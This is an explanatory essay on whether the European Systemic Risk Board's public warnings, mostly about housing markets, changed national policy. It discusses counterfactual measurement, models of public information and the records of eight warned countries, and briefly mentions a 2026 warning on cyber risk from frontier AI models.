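# Do public warnings about financial risk change policy or markets? The evidence, and what it implies for expert alerts about AI

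## What a public warning about financial risk is, and how its effect could be known

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads through the rest and damages the wider economy. A single bank can fail without this happening, but the danger is greater when many lenders hold the same kind of asset or owe one another money, because one loss can then set off others. Since the global financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, many governments have assigned a public body to watch for systemic risk. Some of these bodies publish formal warnings, which are official statements that a significant risk exists and which nobody is legally required to act on. One such body, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), has warned 18 countries about their housing markets, the whole European Union about its financial system and, in July 2026, the Union again about cyberattacks that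 use the most capable AI models. It is hard to find out whether such warnings change what governments, banks and households do, mostly because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

### Housing, and the tools that authorities use

Most of the ESRB's warnings concern housing, where it is easy to see how a risk becomes systemic. Mortgages are European households' largest debt and a large share of banks' assets. When the ESRB published its first warnings in November 2016, it described a loop it was worried about, in which house prices fall, households spend less, and banks lose money on their loans and then lend less. Scarcer credit can push prices down further. The loop also works when prices rise. A home becomes worth more as security for a loan, so buyers can borrow more, and their borrowing raises prices again.

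Macroprudential policy means the rules and tools that protect the financial system as a whole, whereas ordinary supervision looks at one firm at a time. Some of these tools, called borrower-based measures, limit how much people can borrow. The loan-to-value (LTV) ratio is the size of a mortgage divided by the value of the home, and under an LTV limit of 80% the buyer of a €300,000 home can borrow at most €240,000. A debt-service limit caps the share of income that goes on loan repayments. With a 40% limit, a household earning €4,000 a month can commit to repayments of at most €1,600 a month.

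Other tools act on banks through their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators require capital in proportion to a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which a safe loan counts for less than a risky one. With a risk weight of 35%, a €200,000 mortgage counts as €70,000, so a 10% capital requirement comes to €7,000. If the weight rises to 50%, the same loan requires €10,000. The countercyclical capital buffer is an extra layer of capital that banks must hold in good times and may use in bad ones. For a bank with €10 billion of risk-weighted assets, a 1% buffer is €100 million.

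Each of these tools immediately hurts someone, such as a couple who cannot get the loan they wanted or a bank that earns less on each mortgage. The benefit is a milder crisis or none at all, perhaps years later, and voters will not see it. Authorities therefore tend to delay tightening, which economists call inaction bias. A warning from outside is partly an attempt to overcome that bias.

### The ESRB and its warnings

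The ESRB began work in January 2011, after the financial crisis had shown that no authority was responsible for monitoring risk across the whole Union. Its General Board includes the European Central Bank (ECB), whose president chairs it, the national central banks and supervisors, the European Commission and a few outside academics. In total, 78 institutions are represented, with 37 votes among them. Decisions can pass by majority, so no single member can block a warning. The Board has no binding powers. *Building on a decade of success* (2024), a review led by the ESRB's own first vice-chair, therefore concludes that others will take the Board's warnings into account only if it can convince them.

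A warning draws attention to a risk and leaves the response to whoever receives it. A recommendation from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) also names remedies and asks the recipient to act or explain why not, and the ESRB later grades the response. In 2016 the ESRB sent its housing warnings to government ministers, with a copy to the head of each national macroprudential authority, because the right response might require changes to tax or housing law that a central bank can't make. The ESRB does some follow-up on warnings too. The ESRB (2019) expected the countries it warned that year to report back within twelve months, and it issued recommendations to six countries it had warned in 2016 whose responses it judged insufficient.

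The ESRB's *Warnings*, a running list on its website, gives the dates on which the Board adopted and published each one.

| Adopted | Published | Days between | Addressees and subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2016 | 28 November 2016 | 67 | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, on housing |
| 27 June 2019 | 23 September 2019 | 88 | The Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland and Norway, on housing |
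| 2 December 2021 | 11 February 2022 | 71 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein and Slovakia, on housing |
| 22 September 2022 | 29 September 2022 | 7 | The EU and its national supervisors, on the financial system in general |
| 25 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 12 | All institutions of the EU and its member states, on cyber risk from frontier AI models |

The list includes only the warnings the Board chose to publish. It decides case by case, reasoning that disclosure can help foster compliance, so it expected publishing these warnings to do some good, or at least no harm.

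A housing warning is about three pages long, and most of it is evidence. In the ESRB's *Warning on medium-term vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sector of Bulgaria* (2021), the Board noted that, after inflation, house prices were rising at an annual rate of about 7% in mid-2021, up from about 3.5% a year earlier, and mortgage lending was growing by 13%. It also gave reasons for less concern, noting that mortgage loans in Bulgaria came to 27% of national income, against 52% in the EU as a whole, and that Bulgarian banks held a lot of capital. The warning itself is a single paragraph at the end, which lists rapid credit growth, signs of overvalued homes and the absence of borrower-based measures as the main weaknesses. Officially, such a text prescribes no remedy, but the Board also wrote that introducing borrower-based measures "would be appropriate", so a minister reading it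 could hardly have doubted what the Board wanted.

### Four things that "it worked" can mean

People who ask whether a warning worked may mean different events. A government or central bank may adopt a policy. Lenders may change their loan terms. Market prices may move, such as the price of bank shares or the cost of insuring a bank's debt against default. Or the risk itself may fall, so that a given shock would do less damage. These events are easy to confuse because one can lead to the next, but each can also happen alone.

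If a government introduces a loan-to-value limit of 90% in a country where banks already refuse to lend above 85%, the law changes but borrowers are unaffected. Lending can also change without a new rule, as when a bank's board reads a warning, grows nervous about its mortgages and asks for larger deposits. Anyone who counts only official measures will miss that change.

Market prices are even harder to interpret. They respond to new information, but the direction of a price change doesn't show whether the financial system has become safer. If bank shares fall on the day of a warning, investors may have learned that the banks are in more danger than they thought. They may equally have concluded that tighter rules are coming, which would reduce profits but make the system more stable. If prices don't change, investors may have ignored the warning or already known its content.

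A country can adopt recommended policies while the risk persists, so compliance grades do not measure risk. In February 2022 the ESRB (2022) reported on six countries that had received warnings in 2016 and recommendations in 2019. It graded Luxembourg fully compliant, and Denmark and Sweden largely compliant. Yet it listed all three, with Finland and the Netherlands, among the countries where vulnerabilities had persisted despite new measures. In most cases house prices had kept rising, or were rising faster, and lending standards for new mortgages had not clearly improved. The measures may still have helped, since prices and debts might have climbed further without them.

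Some tools are not meant to change what borrowers do. A larger capital buffer helps a bank survive losses on its mortgages, but the households may owe as much as before and cut their spending just as sharply when trouble comes. Whether risk fell therefore depends on whether we measure the bank's risk or the households'.

Risk is also the hardest of the four to observe, because it concerns events that mostly do not happen. After the general warning of September 2022, the financial system held up, and the ESRB's High-Level Group noted with relief that some of the dangers had not materialised. That could mean that the warning made banks more careful, that it was too gloomy, or that Europe was lucky.

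### Why before-and-after comparison misleads

The same High-Level Group wrote that the housing warnings "triggered" a tightening of measures in all 18 countries that received them. It judged the measures sufficient in eight of those countries and insufficient in ten. Nobody disputes that the countries tightened after the warnings, but "triggered" also implies that at least some of them would have done less, or done it later, if the ESRB had not issued a warning. What would have happened without the warning is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the same country both with and without a warning, so researchers have to estimate the counterfactual from something else, usually from countries that received no warning.

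The problem is that the ESRB warns countries where it sees danger, rather than countries picked at random. National authorities have their own staff and data on house prices, so they can see the danger too, and many would tighten their rules without a warning. To see how much this can matter, imagine 100 countries, half with a high housing risk and half with a low one. An international board warns 40 of the high-risk countries and 10 of the low-risk ones. A few years later, a researcher counts how many warned and unwarned countries have tightened their rules.

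| Invented figures | Warned | Not warned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk countries that tightened | 32 of 40 (80%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 10 points |
| Low-risk countries that tightened | 3 of 10 (30%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 10 points |
| All countries that tightened | 35 of 50 (70%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 40 points |

Among countries of equal risk, those that were warned are 10 percentage points more likely to tighten. The difference in the bottom row is 40 points because the warned group consists mostly of high-risk countries, which tighten often whether or not anyone warns them. Of the 50 warned countries, 35 tightened. Without warnings, 70% of the 40 high-risk countries and 20% of the 10 low-risk ones would have tightened anyway, which makes 30. The board therefore changed the course of five countries, though a before-and-after tally would attribute all 35 to its warnings.

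The effect of real warnings is harder to measure. The comparison was possible in the invented example because the board warned some low-risk countries and failed to warn some high-risk ones. The ESRB tries to avoid both. By the end of 2021 it had sent housing warnings to 18 of the 31 countries it had assessed in 2019 (the 28 EU members at the time, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). That leaves 13 for comparison, and many of those had calmer markets.

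The ESRB selects countries on their existing policies as well as their level of risk. In 2016 it picked 11 countries for close study and warned eight. It found no significant medium-term risk in Malta. Estonia and Slovakia did have vulnerabilities, but the ESRB expected existing policies or institutions to contain them. (It warned the United Kingdom without judging its policies, given the uncertainty after the vote to leave the EU.) The ESRB applied the same test in 2019 and named seven countries whose policies it considered sufficient: Austria, Estonia, Ireland, Malta, Portugal, Slovakia and the United Kingdom. These seven had similar risks to the warned countries and received no new warning, but comparing the two groups would make the warning seem to prompt new policies even if it had no effect. The seven went without a warning because they had already acted, and a country that has just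 brought in a full set of mortgage limits has little reason to bring in more.

The comparison can also understate a warning's effect. Haastrup and Rismanchi (2017), in *Assessing vulnerabilities and policy stances*, observed that a number of EU countries had no borrower-based measures even though vulnerabilities prevailed. Such a country has plenty of room to tighten, but its finance minister may dislike mortgage limits, or its central bank may lack the legal power to set them. In that case, it would have continued to do nothing without a warning. If a warning led it to tighten even slightly, the effect would be substantial, but the country would still lag behind more willing countries in a comparison. Matching countries by risk, as in the invented example, therefore removes one bias but leaves another whose direction is not obvious in advance.

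### Dates, insiders and shared shocks

A researcher who has found two countries alike in every relevant way must still decide when the warning happened. In each of the three housing rounds, the ESRB gave the addressees time to respond before it published, so ministers had the text two to three months before the public did. They could act in the interval, and some authorities that received recommendations, the stronger instrument, did so. When the ESRB published its recommendations to Austria and Germany in February 2022, it reported that both countries had announced new measures since it issued them. A study that measures from the publication date counts those measures as part of the period before the intervention and finds too small an effect.

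The ESRB's High-Level Group went further and argued that national authorities who know a warning or recommendation may come will act beforehand to avoid it. This is plausible, and a country that did so would be placed in the comparison group as one that tightened without a warning, making warnings look less effective than they are. But the argument is hard to use as evidence, because it lets a supporter of the ESRB count any tightening as a success, whether or not a warning came first. Testing it would require some sign that the authorities had the ESRB in mind when they acted, such as minutes or dated correspondence.

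Bulgaria, for example, decided in September 2021 to raise its countercyclical capital buffer from 0.5% to 1%, effective October 2022. The warning came in December 2021, after the decision but before the increase took effect.

Bulgaria's buffer was twice as high a year after the warning as it had been a year before, but the ESRB itself recorded that the decision to raise it came before the warning. Bulgarian officials may already have known in September what the Board was likely to conclude, though the dates alone cannot show whether they did.

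National central banks sit on the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which issues the warnings, so the board may well know of national plans before it warns. The authority that receives a copy of the warning may have helped to discuss it, supplied its figures and voted on it. A planned policy could therefore lead to the warning, rather than the reverse. A central bank that wants mortgage limits but faces a reluctant government has good reason to welcome outside support, and the ESRB's High-Level Group acknowledged that authorities facing political obstacles may welcome a recommendation. If the limits follow, the warning may have helped the central bank overcome political resistance, or the limits may have been coming anyway. The ESRB relies on majority voting and an impartial secretariat to keep national interests from distorting its judgement, but these don't prevent national plans from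 influencing when it issues a warning.

A shock that hits every country at once can also be mistaken for the effect of a warning. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries relaxed or delayed macroprudential measures they had already scheduled, and by December 2021 the ESRB considered the recovery strong enough for policy to adjust again. Countries that tightened in 2022 may have been responding to a warning or resuming plans they had shelved in 2020. The usual remedy is to subtract the change in unwarned countries from the change in warned ones, to remove the effect of the shared shock. If 60% of warned countries and 45% of unwarned ones tightened in some period, the estimated effect of the warning is 15 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the warning, which is doubtful when the ESRB singled out the warned countries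 for rapid credit growth and weak policy.

Even this remedy is unavailable for the two most recent warnings. The general warning of 2022 and the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) both went to the whole EU, so there is no unwarned member state to compare with. The timing of the 2026 warning doesn't help isolate its effect either. Five days before publication, the Board had announced in the ESRB's *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting* (2026) that it now considered cyber risk severe, so part of the news was already public. On the day of publication, the ECB, as banking supervisor, released a letter asking the heads of the euro area's significant banks for an action plan from each bank by 31 October 2026. The Board welcomed this letter in the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*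 (2026). A bank that produced a plan was responding to its supervisor and may not have read the ESRB's warning.

Comparing the banks that the letter reached with EU banks that it did not, such as those outside the euro area, could in principle show what the letter added. That comparison could not show the effect of the warning, which covered both groups. Measuring that effect would require a comparison with banks outside the EU, but those banks use much of the same software, face the same attackers and have their own supervisors issuing alerts about the same AI models.

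## Theory: why a warning without legal force might work or fail

Whether a warning can overcome inaction bias depends on what causes the bias. Better evidence may persuade an authority that is waiting because it is unsure of the danger, but may make no difference if the authority is waiting because a minister opposes tightening.

### Why authorities delay

Keller (2019), in *Debiasing Macroprudential Policy*, traced the bias to five causes. Politicians and banks press against tightening because its costs come before its benefits. Economists know little about how well the tools work, so they cannot agree on triggers that would oblige an authority to use them. Most authorities must support economic growth as well as stability. Risks also cross borders, so a country that tightens alone may gain little. Finally, officials are prone to disaster myopia, the tendency to underestimate rare catastrophes.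 People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, and they treat a small enough probability as zero. Martin Taylor, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament in 2018 that the time since the last crisis was making it harder to stay vigilant.

Some delay is sensible, though. Schammo (2019), in *Inaction in Macroprudential Supervision*, compared the authority to a firm choosing when to invest. Waiting has value when the future is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse and the decision-maker can choose when to act, and macroprudential policy often meets all three conditions. But waiting only helps with uncertainty that time will resolve. An authority that doesn't know what a loan-to-value limit will do can find out by introducing one, but not by waiting. A crisis is also harder to reverse than a mortgage limit. Schammo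 still thought it an overstatement to say that authorities slide mechanically into inaction, since some central banks have made financial stability a goal of their own or need it for their monetary policy.

### The ECB's power to tighten

The EU's most forceful answer to inaction bias is the ECB's power to set higher capital buffers for banks than the national authority has chosen. This power comes from Article 5(2) of the regulation that made the ECB a bank supervisor, and it covers the banking union, which consists of the euro area and any other EU countries that opt in. Under its own rules, the ECB can act even where the national authority has set no buffer. It can only tighten requirements, and it must impose them on banks itself because the power does not let it give orders to the national authority. It cannot use tools that come from national law, such as borrower-based measures.

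Schammo thought this power does not remove the reasons national authorities fail to act. If an authority does nothing because voters and banks would object, they will still object when the ECB can act instead. The authority may prefer to leave the unpopular decision to the ECB and blame it for the costs. Schammo thought this temptation was limited, because national authorities keep the main responsibility and would have to answer for a crisis. But an authority that the ECB overrules on a capital buffer keeps all its powers, so it has less to fear than a national supervisor of smaller banks, which can lose the everyday supervision of a bank to the ECB.

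### Five ways a warning could work

An ESRB warning compels even less than this. It could still have an effect by telling people something new, giving many of them a common point of reference, giving policymakers political cover, damaging a reputation or suggesting that stronger powers may be used later. Who reacts, when and how would differ between these routes, so evidence on this can help to tell them apart.

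A central bank that supplied the figures and voted on the text is unlikely to learn anything new from a warning. A finance minister, a bank's board or a foreign investor still may, especially from its comparisons with other countries. If they do, the warning should change their forecasts, an effect that later experiments on beliefs can test directly. The warning should matter most to readers with poor data, and very little when it repeats the central bank's latest financial stability report. Addressees should start to respond when they receive the text, whether or not the ESRB publishes it.

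A public warning gives people a common point of reference, which can matter even if they learn nothing new from it. Lenders may all know that mortgages have become too risky but keep making them, because a bank that tightens alone loses customers to its rivals. A public warning gives each bank a reason to expect the others to tighten too. Sending the same text privately to every bank would do much less, because no bank would know what the others had read. If warnings work this way, lenders should change their terms at about the same time after publication, including those whose own data had shown the problem long before.

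Political cover helps a supervisor who wants to tighten but needs the consent of a reluctant ministry. Keller argued that evidence can protect an authority from political and industry pressure, and that once the evidence supports action, an authority that does nothing has to explain why. Opponents also cannot easily dismiss an outside warning as the central bank's own ambition. If warnings work this way, there should be a proposal that stalled before the warning and passed after it, with supporters citing the warning. The effect should be large where the supervisor is willing and the ministry holds the power, and small where the supervisor can act alone. Cover may not be enough, since the Dutch ministry did not follow even its own country's committee.

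A government may also worry about its reputation, because a published warning can embarrass it before voters or raise its borrowing costs. It would then try to act before publication, or press the ESRB not to publish. A warning certain to stay secret would not create this pressure, though it could still inform the government. A government protecting its reputation also has reason to choose measures that look good, so some of the resulting rules should be too loose to affect many borrowers.

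The last possibility is that addressees comply because they fear the ECB will act if they don't. The ECB's president chairs the ESRB, so a national authority might take a warning as a sign that the ECB is considering using its power to impose tighter capital measures in the banking union. If so, countries in the banking union should respond more than countries outside it, and they should respond with capital measures. The threat is a poor explanation for mortgage limits, which the ECB cannot impose. It also cannot explain much in the eight countries, including Sweden, Norway and Hungary, that were outside the banking union when they received a housing warning. Even inside the union, the threat was uncertain. In September 2018 Yves Mersch, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, suggested that only national authorities could start the procedure for tightening capital measures. Schammo pointed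 out that this contradicted the ECB's own rules, but a ministry that believed Mersch would have had little reason to fear ECB action.

### When soft powers are enough

Before the ESRB had issued any warnings, lawyers asked whether it could be effective. Ferran and Alexander (2011), in *Can Soft Law Bodies be Effective*, began with international bodies such as the Financial Stability Board, a forum of finance ministries, central banks and regulators that also cannot bind its members. They argued that non-binding standards can be powerful when others give people reasons to follow them. The International Monetary Fund uses such standards as benchmarks when it assesses countries, and investors may charge less to governments and banks that meet them. Publicity can add pressure, although it may produce promises more easily than changes in practice.

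They expected the ESRB to be stronger than these global bodies because EU law puts duties on the institutions around it. National authorities must give it the information it needs. The EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities must take the "utmost account" of its warnings and recommendations. If the addressee of a recommendation neither acts nor gives a good reason for not acting, the ESRB can refer the matter to the Council, where national ministers meet. A warning has less legal support because its addressee has no duty to act or explain.

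Ferran and Alexander therefore also put great weight on reputation. To protect its credibility, the Board would have to avoid both missing dangers that materialised and warning of dangers that did not. They thought its links to binding powers could make this harder, because a body whose words have legal consequences may become cautious and bureaucratic while still depending on others to act.

Critics doubted the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) from the start. A UK House of Commons committee said it might become a "toothless talking shop" that duplicated existing work, though the committee also warned against underestimating its potential influence. The economist Willem Buiter argued that central bankers lacked the political legitimacy to trade economic aims against political ones, and the economist Anne Sibert criticised the Board's size and lack of diversity. Ferran and Alexander partly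 agreed with the critics, noting that fear of unsettling markets might stop the Board from publishing warnings and that this caution could become a habit. Publication requires a two-thirds majority, and the first public warning came almost six years after the ESRB began work. The delay fits their concern, although a young institution might have moved slowly for other reasons.

A lack of direct power may also have advantages. Ehrmann and Schure (2020), in *The European Systemic Risk Board*, suggested that it could help the ESRB stay independent and objective in the long run. They compared the ESRB with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States and has no regulatory authority. Fielding, Lo and Yang (2010), in *The National Transportation Safety Board*, had proposed that agency as a model for managing systemic risk, calling its recommendations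 "remarkably effective" at reducing deaths when regulators and industry adopted them. This is good evidence that the advice was sound, but it doesn't show how often a body without powers can get its advice adopted. The comparison also makes the ESRB's prospects look too good, because the ESRB has to persuade people during a boom that a crash is possible, while accident investigators explain an accident that everyone has seen.

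### Why a public signal carries so much weight

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) expresses the idea of a common point of reference mathematically. In its model, each person in a large group wants to match their action to the true state of the world, but also to stay close to what everyone else does. The number r, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of this second motive. A person's best action is (1 − r) times their estimate of the truth, plus r times their estimate of the average action.

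Suppose that the people are mortgage lenders and the truth is how far homes are overvalued. Each lender sees a public signal, such as a warning, which all of them know that all have seen. Each also has a private signal, such as its own loan data. Both signals contain random errors. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so a more accurate signal has a higher precision. If the public signal has precision a and the private signal has precision b, a lender who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of a/(a + b). In the model's only equilibrium, its weight is

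a / (a + b(1 − r))

and the private signal gets the rest. The table sets both precisions to 1. In its last column homes are really overvalued by 10%, the warning mistakenly puts the figure at 20%, and the lenders' private estimates average 10%.

| Coordination motive r | Weight on the warning | Overvaluation the average lender acts on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 16.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 18.3% |

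The warning is equally accurate in the top and bottom rows. It counts for more in the bottom row because a lender knows that its rivals have read the warning but have not seen its data. When the lender estimates the truth, it gives its own data a weight of one half. That weight falls to a quarter when it estimates what the others believe on average, and to an eighth when it estimates what they believe about one another's beliefs. Even a rational lender has to take all these guesses into account if it cares about the others' actions, and the warning increasingly dominates them.

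A body without legal powers can therefore have a large influence, even on people whose own information is just as good. The same mechanism makes its mistakes damaging. Errors in private data tend to cancel out across many lenders, but an error in the warning affects them all. In the example, a mistake of 10 percentage points in the warning shifts the average lender by 5 points when r is 0 and by 8.3 points when r is 0.8.

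### The dispute over whether publicity does harm

Morris and Shin measured society's loss as the average squared distance between people's actions and the truth. They found that a slightly more accurate public signal can increase this loss if r is above 0.5 and private information is good enough. Many readers took this as a case for central banks to say less. Svensson (2006) used the same model to argue the opposite in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on the original paper. More public accuracy does harm only when a/b, the ratio of public to private precision, is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which never exceeds one eighth. The public signal would have to be less than an eighth as precise as one person's private information, which Svensson thought extremely unlikely given how much central banks spend on analysis. If the two are equally precise, publishing the signal is always better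 in this model than withholding it.

Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply published alongside the comment, but pointed out that a signal can become more useful as its accuracy rises and still be worse than no signal. It does better than silence only if its precision exceeds b(2r − 1). When r is 0.8 and b is 1, that threshold is 0.6. A warning with a precision of 0.5 then produces an expected loss of 1.10, compared with 1.00 under silence, while one with a precision of 1 reduces the loss to 0.72.

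They also questioned the assumption that public and private errors are independent. If the authority and the market share a mistaken belief, an announcement reinforces it. This is a concern for financial warnings because central banks and lenders watch many of the same house prices and credit figures. Svensson's reassurance also rests partly on evidence that the US Federal Reserve forecasts the economy better than private forecasters do, but systemic crises are too rare to establish a similar record for warnings about them.

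Relying heavily on a public signal is not always harmful. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, studied a wider class of models and confirmed that people who want to act alike respond more strongly to public information, which makes the whole economy more volatile. Whether this is harmful depends on how much coordination benefits society. In the original model, coordination has no social value because one person's gain from guessing the others correctly is another's loss. Mortgage lenders in a boom may be different, because it could be in everyone's interest for them to tighten their standards together.

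### How warnings fail

Even a competent board will raise many false alarms. Suppose it examines 100 situations, 10 of which will end in a crisis, and warns in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90. Then 18 of its 26 warnings (69%) are false alarms. A warning that prevents a crisis also looks like a false alarm afterwards. Readers may reasonably start to discount what the board publishes. Ferran and Alexander counted unheeded warnings among the main weaknesses that the financial crisis exposed in non-binding regulation.

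In the Morris and Shin model, readers who discount a warning assign it a lower precision, a. If they come to see it as a quarter as precise as before, its weight falls from 0.50 to 0.20 when r is 0, but only from 0.83 to 0.56 when r is 0.8. People who watch one another keep responding to a source they partly disbelieve because they expect others to respond.

A warning could also start the panic it describes. The model cannot produce a bank run because it always has a single outcome, whereas runs arise when withdrawing money pays only if enough others do so. Morris and Shin cited research on such situations, in which accurate private information can leave only one possible outcome while shared knowledge of the facts allows several. A prominent warning could then make a run possible by giving everyone the same thing to react to. If that happened, money would leave banks whose own condition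 had not changed. Housing warnings carry less of this danger than warnings about a bank's funding, because mortgage borrowers have nothing to withdraw. In emergencies, the ESRB can send the Council a confidential warning instead.

Finally, a warning can take the place of action. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, added a policymaker to the model who could offset part of a shock directly. They found that the best outcome came when the policymaker acted on its information and published none of it, and that more precise disclosure always made matters worse unless someone already had perfect information. The policymaker did less than its information called for, so that private actors still had a reason to use their own. The result assumes that the policymaker reliably follows the best rule, which inaction bias puts in doubt. It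 also applies less well to the ESRB, which has no policy tool of its own, than to a national supervisor that could raise a capital buffer but publishes another warning instead.

Public warnings can also weaken private research. Morris and Shin noted that people who rely mainly on a public signal have less reason to pay for their own information. A bank might study the housing market less, for example, because it expects the central bank to warn of trouble in time.

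## Country records: what governments and supervisors did after ESRB warnings

The ESRB's first eight housing warnings, adopted on 22 September 2016, provide the longest record of how governments respond. Seven of the eight governments replied publicly, according to the ESRB's *A Review of Macroprudential Policy in the EU in 2016* (2017). A follow-up report (ESRB, 2019) listed what each country had done since 2016 and how its house prices and household debt had changed. Eight countries are too few for statistical analysis, but the small number makes it practical to check when each policy began. If a government had already settled on a policy by 22 September 2016, the warning adopted that day did not cause it.

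Ministers learned of the warnings some time after the ESRB adopted them. HM Treasury's *ESRB warning on medium-term vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sector* (2016), a letter of 18 November, shows that the ESRB notified the British government on 13 October, about six weeks before publication on 28 November. In the letter, the government pointed to a step it had already taken, the creation of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee in 2013, and other countries' replies followed the same pattern.

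### The eight countries, measure by measure

In the table, debt means household debt as a share of income, and real growth means growth after inflation. "None known" means only that no earlier decision has been found.

| Country | Measures the ESRB dates to 2016 or later | Decided or under way by 22 September 2016? | Household debt | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Legal power to limit mortgages (2017); recommended lending standards (2018) | Both under discussion | No figure given; mortgage growth slowed | Real growth fell from 8.8% to 4% |
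| Belgium | New risk-weight rule for mortgages (2018) | Half of it in force since 2014; the other half new | Up 4 points since 2015, to 106% | Moderate growth |
| Denmark | Wealth test for heavy borrowers in large cities (2016); limits on risky loan types (2018); countercyclical buffer of 1% | Similar guidance to the wealth test since 2015; for the rest, none known | Down 16 or 18 points, to 230% | Growth slowed, then stopped |
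| Finland | Mortgage limit cut from 90% to 85% of collateral (2018); 15% risk-weight floor (2017 or 2018); further capital buffer (2018) | Mortgage limit in force at 90%; plans for higher capital on mortgages | Up from 113% to 115% | Flat in real terms |
| Luxembourg | 15% risk-weight floor (2016); countercyclical buffer of 0.25% | Floor recommended on 1 July 2016; for the buffer, none known | Up 12 points in three years, to 171% | Growth slowed from about 6% to 3% |
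| Netherlands | LTV limit cut from 102% to 100% (2018) | Yes, on a path set in 2012 | Down from 219% to 209% | Real growth rose from 4.5% to 7.3% |
| Sweden | Repayment rules tied to LTV (2016) and income (2018); countercyclical buffer raised from 1.5% to 2.5% | Unclear for the 2016 rule; for the rest, none known | Up 14 points, to 174% | Growth slowed, with recent falls |
| United Kingdom | Countercyclical buffer of 0.5%, then 1%; annual stress tests | Stress tests already running; the buffer followed a cut in June 2016 | Up from 124% to 129% | Real growth slowed to below 1% |

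At least six of the eight countries had begun work on one of these policies, or had an earlier version in force, before the Board adopted its warnings. The Danish case is easy to overlook because the ESRB dates the rule to 2016. That rule applies to people in Copenhagen and Aarhus who borrow more than four or five times their income. They must have enough wealth to remain solvent if house prices fall by 10% or 25%, depending on how much they borrow. But Danish guidance from 2015 already recommended that people in these cities with large loans relative to their income should stay solvent if prices fell. The 2016 rule may have made this guidance firmer.

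Denmark's 2018 limits, which stop some heavy borrowers from taking loans with short-term interest rates or postponing repayment, are more plausibly an effect of the warning. But the country's Systemic Risk Council had already published a discussion paper on possible property measures and held a conference on them in November 2016. In December it agreed with the ESRB's assessment and said it would continue that work.

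Finland's supervisor planned a risk-weight floor of 10% for mortgages and eventually set it at 15%. This is one of the few cases in the record where a warning might have changed the level of a requirement, although the supervisor may have had other reasons. Finland is also a test of whether a warning gives a willing supervisor political cover. In *Finland alerted to household debt*, the Bank of Finland wrote that it had repeatedly drawn attention to household debt and called for stronger tools. It welcomed the ESRB's support for a power to limit mortgages based on what borrowers can repay. The International Monetary Fund had reached a similar conclusion. More than two years later, the Finnish authorities still did not have that power.

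Most of the measures with no known earlier origin date from 2017 or 2018. New rules normally take a year or more, so the delay doesn't rule out an effect. Four countries raised their countercyclical buffers, but authorities are supposed to do that when lending grows and risks build up, with or without a warning. The British increases of June and November 2017 were partly a return to earlier policy, because the Bank of England had lowered the buffer in 2016, around the vote to leave the EU.

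The pattern of capital measures also counts against the theory that countries comply because they fear the ECB will impose tighter requirements itself. The ECB could not have done so in Denmark, Sweden or the United Kingdom, yet all three raised their buffers. It could have done so in Austria, Belgium, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, but Austria took no capital measure and the ESRB's list has none for the Netherlands.

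### Luxembourg and the Netherlands

Luxembourg's Systemic Risk Committee recommended a 15% floor on mortgage risk weights on 1 July 2016, twelve weeks before the ESRB adopted its warning, but the ESRB lists the floor among the measures taken since 2016. Large banks may calculate risk weights with their own models, which can produce very low figures for mortgages. With the 15% floor, a €200,000 mortgage counts as at least €30,000 when a bank works out how much capital it needs.

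Luxembourg may have acted early to avoid criticism, since the ESRB had begun its assessment in late 2015 and Luxembourg's officials would have known about it. But the floor did not satisfy the Board. The ESRB's *Medium-term vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sector of Luxembourg* (2016) doesn't mention the floor, and the Board concluded that no macroprudential measure addressed the combination of household debt and rising prices. The floor was also mild. The seven banks active in Luxembourg's property lending already had an average risk weight of 16%, so the floor could affect only banks well below that average.

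The limits that the ESRB wanted on borrowing took much longer. The government introduced a bill in December 2017 to create the necessary powers, but parliament had still not passed it when the ESRB wrote its follow-up report. Chronicle.lu's *Systemic Risk Committee calls on banks to cap real estate loans* reported that LTV caps would start on 1 January 2021, in line with the ESRB's 2019 recommendation. That was more than four years after the warning. The recommendation may have sped up the process, but it was not the only cause, because the bill had been introduced before it.

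In the Netherlands, the warning changed even less. The country introduced an LTV limit of 106% in 2012 and, as planned, lowered it by one percentage point a year until it reached 100% in 2018. A limit of 100% still allows someone to buy a €300,000 home entirely with borrowed money, and any fall in its price then leaves the buyer owing more than the home is worth. In 2015 the Dutch Financial Stability Committee had advised the finance ministry to continue down to 90%, which would have cut the largest loan on that home to €270,000. The ministry did not follow this advice, and Dutch law did not require it to explain why.

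In a letter of 21 November, *Warning ESRB/2016/10* (2016), the Dutch Ministry of Finance welcomed the ESRB's analysis, listed reforms the government had already enacted and promised nothing new. On the day the warning came out, finance minister Dijsselbloem told parliament in *Integrale visie op de woningmarkt* (2016) that the analysis offered no new insights and that the cabinet would take no additional measures. This fits the theory that a warning cannot inform a recipient who already knows its content. It also shows that a government can publicly dismiss a warning, at least when the banks are well capitalised and the government has earlier reforms to point to.

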